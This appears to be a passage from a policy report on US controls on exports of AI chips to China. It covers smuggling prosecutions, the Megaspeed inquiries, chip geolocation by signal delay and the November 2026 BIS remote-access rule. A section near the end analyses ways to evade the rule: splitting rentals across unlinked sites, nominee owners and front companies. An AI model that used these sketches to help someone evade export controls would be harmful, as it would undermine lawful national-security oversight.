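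Prosecutors rarely disclose what first alerted them, but the public record shows that they later drew evidence from surveillance footage of the replica servers, text messages, and payments that did not match the paperwork. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Extended prison time possible for illegal exports to China* summarises the California case, in which the exports allegedly ran from October 2022 to July 2025, almost the entire time the controls had been in force. The money came from companies in China and Hong Kong rather than from the listed recipients. In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with deceiving server suppliers about who would use the goods. That case began with an anonymous tip, according to Fortune's *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments* (2025). The minister responsible said that no foreign government had asked for it.

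### Estimates of the total

Prosecutions cover only the smuggling that investigators noticed. In June 2025 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published the best-known estimate of the total: smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. Its researchers relied heavily on press reports of smuggling deals and had to assume how much those reports missed. Nobody has a good basis for that assumption, which is why the range is so wide. Press reports can also include the same chips more than once, since a server may change hands several times, and black-market sellers have reasons to exaggerate their stock.

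The Financial Times reported in July 2025, based on sales contracts, company filings and interviews, that at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in the three months after the US government stopped H20 sales there. This figure is a minimum, and it is hard to extrapolate to other periods because the ban had just pushed up demand.

The Super Micro indictment allows a rough check of the CNAS range. At an assumed $45,000 for each chip and its share of the server, $510 million would pay for about 11,000 chips. If the allegation is right, one group moved more chips in a few weeks of 2025 than the low end of the range for all of 2024. At the same price, the $2.5 billion of purchases comes to about 56,000 chips, although prosecutors have not said how many of those went to China. The low end therefore looks implausible for 2025, but the indictment doesn't show how high the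 true figure might be. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, whose analysis EconoTimes' *Nvidia Chip Smuggling Suspicions Spur Call for Tighter US Export Controls* (2026) summarises, wrote in December 2026 that the scale "remains unknown".

### The claim about DeepSeek V4

If DeepSeek trained V4 on Blackwell chips inside China, as reported, it would be the most consequential known case of chip smuggling, because it would connect smuggled hardware to a particular frontier model. The public evidence is thin. In December 2025 The Information, citing unnamed sources, reported that DeepSeek was using Blackwells that smugglers had installed in Southeast Asian data centres. According to the report, the smugglers dismantled the servers after they passed inspection and shipped the parts to China. Nvidia said it had seen nothing to substantiate such "phantom data centers" and called the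 idea far-fetched, but said it pursued every tip.

In February 2026 a senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Blackwell chips, and that the chips were probably in a data centre in Inner Mongolia. The official would not say how the government knew this or how DeepSeek had obtained the chips. The official also expected DeepSeek to remove technical traces of American hardware before releasing the model. If DeepSeek does so, the absence of traces would not be evidence against the claim, and outsiders have no obvious way to test it.

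The Super Micro indictment followed a month later. It doesn't mention DeepSeek, but it alleges the use of thousands of replica servers, which makes a staged data centre more believable. The claim is plausible, but it still rests on one anonymous official with access to intelligence and one anonymously sourced article.

### Megaspeed's purchases and owners

Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, bought its Nvidia hardware openly, and bought far more than any of the companies in the prosecutions above. A New York Times investigation of October 2025, summarised in World Trade Scanner's *Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*, put its purchases at $2 billion. Later reports raised the total to about $12 billion.

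Megaspeed split from 7Road in 2023. The Times described 7Road as a Chinese gaming company with state-backed investors, while Senator Tom Cotton (2025), in a letter asking the Commerce Department to investigate, called it a government-owned cloud company. According to McGuire, about three weeks after BIS announced the headquarters test in October 2023, ownership of Megaspeed passed from a holding company belonging to Alice Huang, a Chinese executive of the firm, to a newly founded Singapore entity. Four days later, Nvidia certified Megaspeed as a cloud partner, although Megaspeed had no customers and no experience of running data centres. Megaspeed held $5.7 million in cash at the end of the year. It then signed up Alibaba as a major customer and raised billions of dollars.

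From November 2023 on, suppliers needed a licence for every delivery of advanced chips to Megaspeed if its real parent was in China, even if the chips never left Malaysia. They needed none if it was a genuine Singapore company. In its 2025 reply, reported in Tom's Hardware's *Singapore company alleged to have helped China*, Nvidia said that Megaspeed's sole owner and operator was a company outside China, that none of its shareholders were Chinese, and that Nvidia's own checks had found no sign of diversion. Former US officials told the Times that the links to China should have ruled out the sales anyway.

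Megaspeed bought most of the first $2 billion worth of Nvidia chips through Aivres, the American subsidiary of the server maker Inspur. Inspur is on the Entity List, but selling chips to its subsidiary inside the United States is not an export, so the sales needed no licence. McGuire wants Congress to close this gap by barring Chinese companies in the United States from buying or leasing the chips. In the Houston case, the supplier was in North Carolina, and a legal note on the case, Mondaq's *DOJ announces shutdown of major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*, advises sellers to identify the end user even when the customer is American.

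### The inquiries

The Commerce Department began looking into Megaspeed in 2024. The Express Tribune's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026) reports that Commerce and the Justice Department published the main dates in a joint statement in November 2026. In May 2025 Commerce asked Nvidia for its records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June federal agents visited the company in Singapore and interviewed Alice Huang. Local police took part, according to CNA's *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). The investigation had by then become criminal, and the Justice Department took over the lead after the visit. The departments did not announce any findings from the visit.

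The reason Commerce stopped its own inquiry is disputed. According to Stanciuc's *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in* (2026), the New York Times reported that the department did so after Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, intervened. EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) instead links the pause to a request from the Justice Department. Teter told House investigators that he had raised the matter with Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, who referred him to the enforcement staff, and that they told him it would be "highly unusual" to discuss a continuing investigation. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's Republican majority published this account in *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026).

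The official version is credible, since a regulator would normally step back when prosecutors take over. But a criminal investigation does not stop deliveries, and BIS had two tools that would have. It could have put Megaspeed on the Entity List or sent Nvidia an "is informed" letter, which tells a company that it needs a licence to supply a particular customer. Nvidia says it received no such letter. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has blamed Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick for not blacklisting Megaspeed sooner, according to Gioino (2026), in *Troubling and potentially telling*.

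Nvidia says it voluntarily blocked all sales to Megaspeed in June 2025, but Teter testified that he ordered the block in October. He also said that Nvidia might not have mentioned its block on firms associated with Alice Huang to the manufacturers that build its chips into servers and sell them in Southeast Asia. Malaysian trade records found by Bloomberg show that Megaspeed still imported at least 17,544 GB300s, among Nvidia's best chips, in November 2025. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that they were worth about $787 million. Nvidia's spokesman said that Commerce had since allowed the company to send Megaspeed parts and replacement components, but these can hardly account for a shipment of that size. The chips more likely came through other suppliers, and McGuire mentions Aivres as one possibility.

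Bloomberg also found that Nvidia had given US officials a count of the chips Megaspeed bought through hardware partners that was 50,000 too low. In November 2025 Nvidia had said that its inventory checks found everything in its place. A month later it said it had found the missing hardware in other warehouses, without giving a number. It told Washington that it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them said they had no Megaspeed equipment. The undercount could be poor bookkeeping, since Nvidia sells much of its output through other firms, but Nvidia cannot vouch for where a customer's chips are if it does not know how many the customer has.

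Singapore's police said in October 2025 that they were investigating suspected breaches of domestic law, according to Cherney of Reuters. They detained Alice Huang at some point that year. Malaysia's trade ministry said there was no clear evidence of violations, as Crypto News Navigator's *Megaspeed's Nvidia imports far exceed usage data* reports. Megaspeed did not respond to Reuters at the time, but said in November 2026 that Huang had left in August 2025.

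### Congress steps in

The affair became a public matter in November 2026, when Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after admitting an extramarital affair, reportedly with Alice Huang (they are not related). He returned to the post later that month. For the export case, what matters is whether the relationship made Nvidia more lenient. Asked whether Jensen Huang had wanted him to approach the government about Megaspeed as a favour to her, Teter said one "must consider the possibility".

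A Senate letter of 12 November urged Commerce to close gaps involving smuggling, remote access and Chinese companies' American subsidiaries. The senior Democrats on two House committees then asked Lutnick for records on whether Nvidia had contacted the investigators, and whether Commerce had halted the inquiry or transferred it to the Justice Department. They gave him until 1 December to answer, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). BIS issued its rule on renting chips abroad in the same weeks. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, then demanded that Commerce preserve its records on Nvidia, Megaspeed and Super Micro. He also asked for a list of every "is informed" letter since January 2025, which should establish what the government told Nvidia.

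Jensen Huang's testimony added little about the chips. In a closed interview on 1 December, he could not recall how many Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, what checks Nvidia had made or why it had stopped selling, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026). This is again the majority's summary, not a transcript. In his prepared statement, he said that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. He changed his position on smuggling in general. In 2025 he had said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", but two days after the interview he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips, according to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026). The committee authorised a subpoena for Lutnick in case he did not appear voluntarily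 on 17 December.

Prosecutors had subpoenaed Nvidia for information about both Megaspeed and the Super Micro products, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US DOJ sends subpoenas to Nvidia*. As of 11 November, no charges against Megaspeed or Nvidia had been reported. By 8 December, prosecutors were making the unproven allegation that Megaspeed and its Chinese customers had obtained restricted Nvidia technology through an elaborate evasion scheme, according to Chastain's *DOJ Targets Alleged NVIDIA Chip Pipeline to China Involving Megaspeed* (2026).

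### Diversion or rental

Megaspeed's defenders could argue that the company put its chips in Malaysia and Indonesia and rented them to Alibaba and others, who used them over a network. Until November 2026, no rule required a licence for that, so long as Megaspeed itself was not Chinese. The Times found Megaspeed chips in both countries that seemed to serve customers in China remotely, which partly supports this account.

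The other story is that some of the chips went on to China. US officials became suspicious when they found that Megaspeed's imports did not match the capacity of the data centres it had disclosed, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's biggest SEA customer exposes the limits of US AI export controls*. A 2024 investor presentation in Chinese described a large cluster in an unnamed "specific area". Investigators then found a company in China that used the same branding and was advertising jobs near a site in Shanghai for work on restricted Nvidia chips. This is suggestive, but a firm that rents chips in Malaysia might well employ engineers in Shanghai to run them.

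Inspectors could, in principle, get better evidence. Every chip has a serial number, so an inspector with complete sales records could look for each one. Electricity use is harder to fake than a label. A GB300 uses roughly 1.9 kilowatts, including its share of the rack's power, so the 17,544 chips imported in November 2025 would draw more than 30 megawatts at full load, which would show up in the data centres' power bills. Inspectors could also check rental income, because chips rented to Alibaba should generate invoices and network traffic in proportion to their number, and any that had left the country would generate neither. Some chips could be sitting unused in a warehouse, as Nvidia said of the missing hardware, but companies do not usually store chips that cost $45,000 each for long.

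All of this would establish only where the chips were. If Megaspeed's ultimate headquarters were in China, its suppliers could have broken the rules even if no chips entered the country. The ownership question depends on shareholder agreements and the source of the money, which an inspection of server racks cannot reveal. Such a breach would not be an isolated case. FDD's *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026), by a Washington think tank, takes the BIS guidance of May 2026 as a sign that American firms may have sold chips to Chinese subsidiaries abroad for more than a year.

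### What BIS can check

BIS has a small enforcement staff. Its entire budget for fiscal 2025, which covered export controls on all goods, was about $191 million, well under half the value of what the Super Micro defendants allegedly diverted in a few weeks. A critic quoted by CyberScoop blamed "chronic underresourcing" and said one shipment of these chips could cost more than a year of BIS enforcement. In 2025 the bureau had a single export control officer for Southeast Asia, the region involved in most of the smuggling cases. Congress has since given BIS more money, and the roughly 90 enforcement officers it has hired will help, although officers based in the United States cannot easily inspect warehouses in Malaysia.

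More visits alone would not be enough. Inspectors usually need the host government's cooperation and often announce their visits in advance, which allegedly gave the Super Micro defendants time to prepare. A visit also shows only what is there that day, and in some cases smugglers have waited until the inspector left and then removed the chips from the servers. Companies' own follow-up can also be lax. Teter told the House committee that in 2025 he might not have taken a failure to locate up to 50 Blackwell chips as a sign of smuggling.

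The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a bipartisan Senate bill, would pay whistleblowers between 10 and 30 per cent of the fines that result from their information, much as the Securities and Exchange Commission does for financial fraud. This suits chip smuggling because many people may be in a position to report it. The alleged Super Micro scheme, for example, needed brokers, warehouse workers, a logistics firm and executives at the buyer. On a fine in the hundreds of millions of dollars, the reward would exceed what most of them earn in a lifetime. Rewards would be less effective against shell companies, such as the one in Tampa, because they have few assets from which BIS could collect a large fine.

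### Locating a chip by signal delay

The other proposal is for the chips to help prove where they are. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back, and the landmark measures how long the reply takes. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay limits how far away the chip can be. Nobody can prepare the reply in advance, since the number is random, and no other machine can answer for the chip without its key.

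The distance *d* between landmark and chip then has an upper limit:

d ≤ c × t / 2

where *t* is the round-trip time and *c* is the speed of light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond. Suppose a landmark in Singapore gets a valid reply after 10 milliseconds. The chip is then at most 300 × 10 / 2 = 1,500 kilometres away. In practice it must be closer, since signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of that speed and the chip needs time to compute its signature. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so even a perfect connection would take more than 17 milliseconds. The chip is not in Shenzhen.

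A smuggler can only add delay, so a fast reply is strong evidence that the chip is near the landmark, provided nobody has extracted its key. A slow reply may mean that the chip has moved, or only that the network is congested. Silence is also ambiguous, because an owner can disconnect a chip or keep it in a box. Regulators would have to treat prolonged silence as a reason to send an inspector, which would at least help a short-staffed bureau decide where to look. The test is also less useful near a border, because a chip in northern Vietnam and one just inside China would give almost the same reading unless there were landmarks close by.

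In the Megaspeed case, such checks could have shown within minutes which of the connected chips were still in Malaysia and Indonesia, but not who was using them.

Nvidia has resisted government mandates. In August 2025 it published a statement against "kill switches" and hidden access in chips, arguing that any built-in control would give hackers an opening and damage trust in American technology. This is a good argument against a mechanism for disabling chips remotely, but a weaker one against a location check, which needs only a signed reply and a clock. Nvidia seems to accept at least the technical part of this, since Reuters reported in December 2025 that it had built its own location software, which uses the delay in communication with Nvidia's servers. Installing the software is optional, so a smuggler presumably wouldn't do it.

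Chinese regulators object to tracking in exported chips. When they summoned Nvidia over the H20 in July 2025, they cited American lawmakers' calls for it. Their worry is understandable, as a chip that regularly answers a foreign server gives that server's owner some information about the data centre. Supporters of a mandate might reply that BIS does not want the most advanced chips in China anyway, but the requirement would also apply to customers in Malaysia or Brazil, some of whom may share China's suspicion and be able to buy from Huawei instead.

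The Chip Security Act would make such checks compulsory. Cotton introduced it in the Senate in May 2025, and members of both parties sponsored a companion bill in the House. As introduced, it would give Commerce 180 days to require a location mechanism in exported advanced chips, and require sellers to tell BIS when they had credible information that a chip had been diverted. The reporting duty might have mattered more for Megaspeed, where Nvidia's records were in doubt. The bill was still pending in early December 2026, and McGuire listed it among those Congress could take up before the end of the year. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

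## Renting chips abroad and the US remote access rule of November 2026

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips could lawfully rent them in Malaysia or Japan, because remote use did not count as an export. An export meant sending hardware, software or technology to somebody abroad, and a customer who logs in to another company's machines receives none of these. It uploads its own data and training program, runs the program on the chips, and downloads the weights of its own model. BIS advised in January 2009 that supplying computing capacity through a grid or cloud was not subject to the export regulations, and confirmed this in 2014, according to a client alert from the law firm Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

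A customer without a fast connection can carry the data to the rented chips on hard drives. In March 2025, according to the Wall Street Journal, four Chinese engineers flew from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur with suitcases full of drives. These held data for training a model on about 300 rented servers with Nvidia chips. The engineers planned to bring the finished model home, and no controlled item entered China.

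Two main limits applied. According to Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau headquartered* (2026), the headquarters test had covered Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries since November 2023, so a Chinese company renting chips abroad had to use a non-Chinese supplier. In May 2025 BIS also warned that suppliers might need a licence if they knew the chips would train models for Chinese military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Ordinary commercial training remained unrestricted.

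### Who rented what

In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal traced 32 racks of Blackwell servers, with about 2,300 chips, to a data centre in Jakarta. Aivres, the Inspur subsidiary that also supplied Megaspeed, had sold them to the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat. Indosat's customer was INF Tech, an AI start-up in Shanghai. A month later the Financial Times reported that Tencent had secured access to most of the roughly 15,000 Blackwells of Datasection, a Japanese marketing company that had moved into cloud computing, at a site in Osaka. In March 2026 the Journal reported that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, planned to use about 36,000 Blackwells that Aolani Cloud was installing in Malaysia.

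On the reported facts, none of these deals needed a licence, because the chips belonged to non-Chinese companies and BIS was not then enforcing any licence requirement for Indonesia, Japan or Malaysia. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were using data centres in Southeast Asia to train their newest language models, not only to serve foreign customers nearby.

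The total computing power involved is unknown. EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026) notes that BIS did not quantify it when announcing the new rule. The three deals total about 53,000 Blackwell chips, which have roughly the TPP of 120,000 H100s. That figure includes some capacity that was only planned, but it excludes Megaspeed and any unreported deals.

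### The new control, section 744.24

BIS released its interim final rule on 16 November 2026, and the rule took effect on publication three days later. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Commerce used its authority under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to skip the usual public comment. That act also shields most BIS decisions from the usual court challenges to regulations. BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), said they had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write. BIS staff will still have to interpret the rule and decide on the licences.

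The central provision is a new section of the export regulations, § 744.24. It requires a supplier to obtain a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if it has "knowledge" that they are destined for a data centre that will give a Chinese company access to a significant volume of computing power. "Chinese" here means any company caught by the headquarters test, so the control also covers Russian and Iranian customers.

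According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), officials will review applications case by case. This is milder than the presumption of denial that Tencent would face for installing its own Blackwell chips in Osaka. BIS could approve rentals on a large scale without amending the rule, and the rule's main effect would then be to give the government a record of who is renting what.

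In the export regulations, "knowledge" covers awareness of a high probability as well as certainty, and officials can infer it when somebody deliberately avoids finding out. If a chipmaker's customer in Johor has no visible source of income except a contract with Alibaba, the chipmaker can't escape the rule by not asking about the contract. A seller who made reasonable checks and was deceived has not broken this rule, but that would be no defence under the stricter headquarters test.

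The control also applies after delivery. Suppose an operator in Jakarta buys 2,000 H100s to serve Indonesian banks, loses those customers, and rents the chips to a company in Hangzhou. The operator then needs a licence for the change of use, even if it bought the chips second-hand and had no part in the original export. Morrison Foerster adds that the usual exemption for foreign-made goods with a small share of American content does not apply, so the control still covers chips built into a Taiwanese or Malaysian server.

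The rule can apply to data centres anywhere abroad, including in Japan or Germany. However, it controls exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries, so it does not cover delivering a chip from California to Virginia. By that wording, a Chinese company can still rent chips inside the United States. The Information reported in 2024 that ByteDance was doing so through the American cloud company Oracle.

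### How much computing power is 12 million TPP?

Access becomes "significant" when it exceeds 12,000,000 TPP in aggregate. It takes 758 of Nvidia's H100s, at 15,832 TPP each, to exceed that (12,000,656 in total). It takes only about 330 of the newer B200s, or 200 GB300s. The deals described above all far exceed this threshold. The table assumes 36,000 TPP for each Blackwell chip, the figure for a B200 in an ordinary server.

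| Rental | Chips | Approximate TPP | Multiple of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF Tech, Jakarta | 2,300 | 83 million | 7 |
| Tencent, Osaka | up to 15,000 | 540 million | 45 |
| ByteDance, Malaysia (planned) | 36,000 | 1.3 billion | 108 |

DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, shows what a developer can do below the threshold. DeepSeek reported 2.788 million GPU-hours for the full training run, on H800s, which have the same TPP as the H100. On 757 chips the run would take

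2,788,000 / 757 ≈ 3,683 hours ≈ 153 days.

DeepSeek took under two months on 2,048 chips to train a model that was close to the frontier at the end of 2024. A company willing to take five months could therefore train a similar model without a licence. Neither figure includes failed attempts or earlier experiments.

Frontier models now take far more computation to train than V3 did. Training V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, by the standard approximation of six operations per active weight per word fragment of training text (6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion). The research group Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶, or 150 times as many. At V3's efficiency, 757 H100s would need roughly sixty years to perform that many operations. Developers rarely publish figures for their 2026 models, but there is no reason to think the leading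 ones took less. The threshold therefore does rule out training a frontier model from scratch on unlicensed rented chips at one site.

The limit is much less of an obstacle to improving an existing model. DeepSeek reported about 147,000 GPU-hours for the reinforcement learning and related steps that turned V3 into R1, its January 2025 reasoning model. On 757 chips this would take eight days. Developers now use far more computing for this stage than DeepSeek did, but a company with a good open-weight model to start from could still do useful work under the limit, because TPP measures the size of the machine and not how long a customer uses it.

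The wording leaves some doubt about whether operators should count Chinese tenants together or separately. In one place the rule refers to computing power supplied to "companies" with Chinese headquarters, and in another to access for "an entity". An operator with ten unrelated Chinese tenants using 500 H100s each is far over the threshold if it counts them together, but under it if it counts them separately. Until BIS clarifies the rule, a careful operator will count them together.

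The rule counts access through "linked data centers" together. According to Morrison Foerster, the term covers sites whose network lets them operate as one, for example by passing work between them and keeping copies of each other's data. Without this clause, an operator could split a large cluster across several neighbouring buildings and count each one as a separate data centre.

### The exception for recommender systems

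The licence requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, the programs that choose the next video on a social network or the products on an online shop's front page. BIS reasons that they don't pose the same threat to national security. The exception matters to ByteDance and the online retailers because they run such systems for hundreds of millions of users outside China, and moving the work back to China would make the systems slower.

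EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) reports that the customer must use the access only for recommendations, and that reporting requirements apply. Compliance will be difficult to check, because the same chips can rank videos and train a language model, and a cloud operator normally doesn't inspect its customers' programs. The operator can see how much power the chips draw and how much data passes between them, which may reveal a long training run, but recommender systems also need training. A false report would at least give prosecutors a written statement to use.

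### The deadline for existing services

Data centres that were already supplying significant computing power to Chinese companies when BIS published the rule have 90 days to get a licence if they want to continue. Counted from 19 November 2026, that period ends on 17 February 2027, and an application still pending then would not be enough.

Operators who miss the deadline "face future export restrictions". This is weaker than a fine or a prosecution, probably because of how export law works. If the chips arrived lawfully, stay in the same racks and keep serving the same customer, there may be no new export or transfer for BIS to penalise. BIS can still withhold the next generation of chips, which may be enough of a threat to a cloud company that has to replace its hardware every few years to stay in business. But an operator set up for a single Chinese tenant might prefer to run its existing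 chips until they wear out.

### Licences for five countries

A separate provision requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who the data centre's customers are. BIS describes these countries as having a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", and the commerce secretary can add others after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser. A server with eight H100s going to a Thai university therefore now needs a licence, even though the university has no Chinese tenants and is far below 12 million TPP.

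The provision excludes companies that are headquartered in the United States or have an ultimate parent there. Stan reports that the exclusion is conditional on monthly reporting. Microsoft can therefore equip a data centre in Johor without a country licence, while its Malaysian competitor has to wait for one from BIS. The argument for the exclusion is that American companies are easier to investigate and have more to lose. It also gives those companies a commercial advantage, which host governments will notice. The exclusion applies only to this provision, so a US cloud company abroad would still need a licence under § 744.24 to serve a large Chinese customer.

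Japan is not on the list, even though Tencent's reported deal was there. The list matches where chips are at risk of being physically smuggled more closely than where they are rented. Malaysia had already said that it would not "allow itself to be used to get around export controls", according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026). BIS also threatens import restrictions, a lower status under the export rules and further licence requirements for countries that tolerate evasion.

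### What a cloud provider has to find out

The rule requires cloud companies to perform "robust due diligence" on their customers, including on direct and indirect ownership or control from China and the other listed countries. The Commerce Department proposed a similar rule in January 2024 that would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report large training runs, but the Biden administration left office without completing it.

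The H200 licences already require screening. Morgan Lewis' *Key US export controls considerations for global data center projects* (2026) describes its purpose as keeping out unauthorised parties, particularly those on US prohibited lists or with links to foreign militaries. A provider can do much of this by checking names against a list. Complying with the November rule takes more work, because most companies based in China are not on any list and the provider has to trace each large customer to its ultimate parent.

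Cloud companies are well placed to do some of this work. Heim and colleagues argued in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) that computing providers could verify customers, keep records and cut off access when necessary. A provider knows who pays, where users log in from and how many chips they use. It can also stop the service within minutes, whereas nobody can recall a chip that is already in China. But providers earn revenue from the customers they would be checking, and few businesses look hard for reasons to turn away a customer as large as ByteDance, whose reported deal with Aolani would fill 36,000 chips.

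### Ways around the rule

Suppose a company in Beijing rents 700 H100s at each of four sites, in Johor, Jakarta, Bangkok and Osaka, from four different operators. Each site has 11.1 million TPP, and the four together have 44 million. If the sites are not linked, none of the four rentals reaches the threshold. If the company itself connects the sites to train one model, they may well count as linked, but each operator sees only its own part and may lack the knowledge the rule requires.

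Splitting work across four clusters is a poor way to train the largest models, because a single training run has to exchange results constantly and connections between cities are far slower than those inside a building. Researchers have found ways to train with less communication, but they lose some efficiency. Splitting works well for almost everything else, since separate clusters can generate practice data, test different designs or answer users' questions without exchanging much. To detect the split, operators or BIS would have to compare customer records across companies and countries.

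A hidden parent company is a more familiar problem. A Chinese developer could have a Singaporean nominee, who holds shares in his own name for someone else, set up a company and sign the contract. The public register would then show a Singaporean owner. A provider that checked only the register might still be liable if it ignored obvious signs, such as payments from Hangzhou, engineers who log in from Chinese addresses, or a new company with little capital that wants $200 million of computing power. A better-prepared front company would hide the first two signs by paying from a Singapore bank and routing its connections through a server there. Megaspeed's ownership is still in dispute after two years of investigation by officials with powers that no cloud provider has.

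A company can also move its headquarters openly. If a Beijing start-up with no Chinese parent really moves its head office to Singapore, a headquarters test may no longer cover it, even if most of its engineers stay in China. BIS would then have to show that the move was a sham.

The third way around the rule is to use chips that are not American, but US controls also cover foreign-made chips that depend on American technology, as nearly all advanced ones do. Another part of the November rule leaves manufacturers in Taiwan fewer ways to show that a chip designed by a Chinese company is outside the controls. Huawei's Ascend chips, made in China, are the more realistic alternative. BIS said in May 2025 that these were probably produced in breach of US rules and that using them could bring penalties. A Malaysian company that also wants to buy from Nvidia would therefore hesitate to use them,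 though an operator with no American business to lose might not. For now, Huawei's limited output is a bigger obstacle than the US rules, since China needs the chips at home.

### Were the earlier rentals legal?

The rule also contains claims about the legal status of earlier data centres with Chinese remote users. Morrison Foerster calls these claims "significant but contestable". If the earlier deals were lawful, the rule closes a gap and operators have 90 days to adapt, but if they were unlawful, suppliers could face penalties over chips worth billions of dollars.

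The operators base their case on the opinions of 2009 and 2014. BIS had told the industry for more than a decade that providing computing power was not an export, and companies arranged their business accordingly. Congress seems to have read the law the same way, since the House passed a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which would have been unnecessary if BIS already had it.

The government's best argument is probably based on the wording of the headquarters test, which covers advanced chips exported "for" entities with Chinese headquarters. The guidance of May 2026 used the same word to describe what BIS was still enforcing (quoted in Holland & Knight, 2026). Chips in a general-purpose data centre are not for any particular tenant, but if an operator orders 36,000 chips because ByteDance has agreed to rent them all, the supplier arguably exported them for ByteDance, whoever owns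 them.

The BIS text weakens this argument, however. It calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls" and says that BIS is now imposing restrictions on remote access. By extending its controls, BIS concedes that the old ones did not cover everything the new one does. The operators have the better case if the data centre is shared. If it was built to order for a single Chinese customer, a court could rule either way, and the contracts would matter more than the general theory.

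### Objections from industry and Beijing

The public can comment until 19 January 2027, and law firms are already telling their clients what to raise. Morrison Foerster highlights the threshold and the way operators must add up linked sites. The complaint about linked sites is fair, because cloud companies link their data centres so that a fire or power cut at one does not interrupt the service, and the rule gives them a reason to separate the machines that serve Chinese customers from the rest. Even before BIS issued the rule, Wang (2026), in *US weighs limits on China's access to chips in overseas data centers*, pointed to the possible compliance burden on cloud and data-centre operators in Southeast Asia. A small operator in Johor, for example, has no department for tracing shareholders through companies in the British Virgin Islands.

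There is also a security objection to the rule. Rented chips stay outside China, where the operator can disconnect them and American officials have some chance of inspecting them. If Chinese companies lose access to them, they will buy more chips from Huawei or import more H200s, and Washington will have less influence over either. The objection is harder to answer because the administration approved the sale of more than 879,000 AI chips for permanent installation in China, yet now requires a licence before a Chinese company can rent 758 H100s in Malaysia. Defenders can reply that the rentals in Jakarta, Osaka and Malaysia involved Blackwells, which BIS does not license for China at all. That answers the objection for those deals, but the threshold does not distinguish between old and new chips.

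Within a day, China's commerce ministry warned of unspecified countermeasures if the United States acted unilaterally, and Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said China would "do what is necessary" to protect its rights, EconoTimes reported. Tang notes that President Trump left for Asia on the day BIS issued the rule, expecting to meet Xi Jinping for the third time that year. Trump had just suggested that Lutnick might have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing. The same concern could influence BIS's licensing decisions under the new rule, since case-by-case review allows it to consider diplomacy.

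### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress had been working on the problem for longer than BIS. The House passed a first version of the Remote Access Security Act in September 2024, but the Senate did not take it up. Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, reintroduced it in 2025, arguing that the existing controls let China "access our tech through the cloud". The House passed it in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. The Senate had still not passed it when BIS issued its rule in mid-November, and the bill will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027 unless the Senate passes it first.

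The bill goes further than the rule in one respect. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) explains that it would let BIS regulate foreign persons' remote access to controlled items through the internet or cloud services. BIS could then license the service itself, whereas under § 744.24 it has to attach the condition to a chip that somebody is exporting or transferring. BIS could regulate a Chinese tenant's access directly, even if the chips it rents arrived years ago, and might also be able to cover rentals inside the United States.

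The November rule has made the bill look less urgent, but the rule has a narrower legal basis, and a later administration could withdraw it as quickly as this one issued it. The bill would give BIS the authority to control remote access, but BIS would still have to decide how much computing power a Chinese customer may rent and how a provider in Johor should establish who the customer is.

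## Limits on access to the models themselves

Rented chips are useful only to a company that wants to train or run its own model. Anyone else can open an account with OpenAI or Anthropic and use a finished model, and American export law has mostly not restricted this. The government has tried twice to control the models directly. In January 2025 BIS put the weights of the strongest models on its control list, and in June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block foreigners' access to two named models. Neither measure is still in force, so the companies themselves set most of the remaining limits.

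### Classification 4E091

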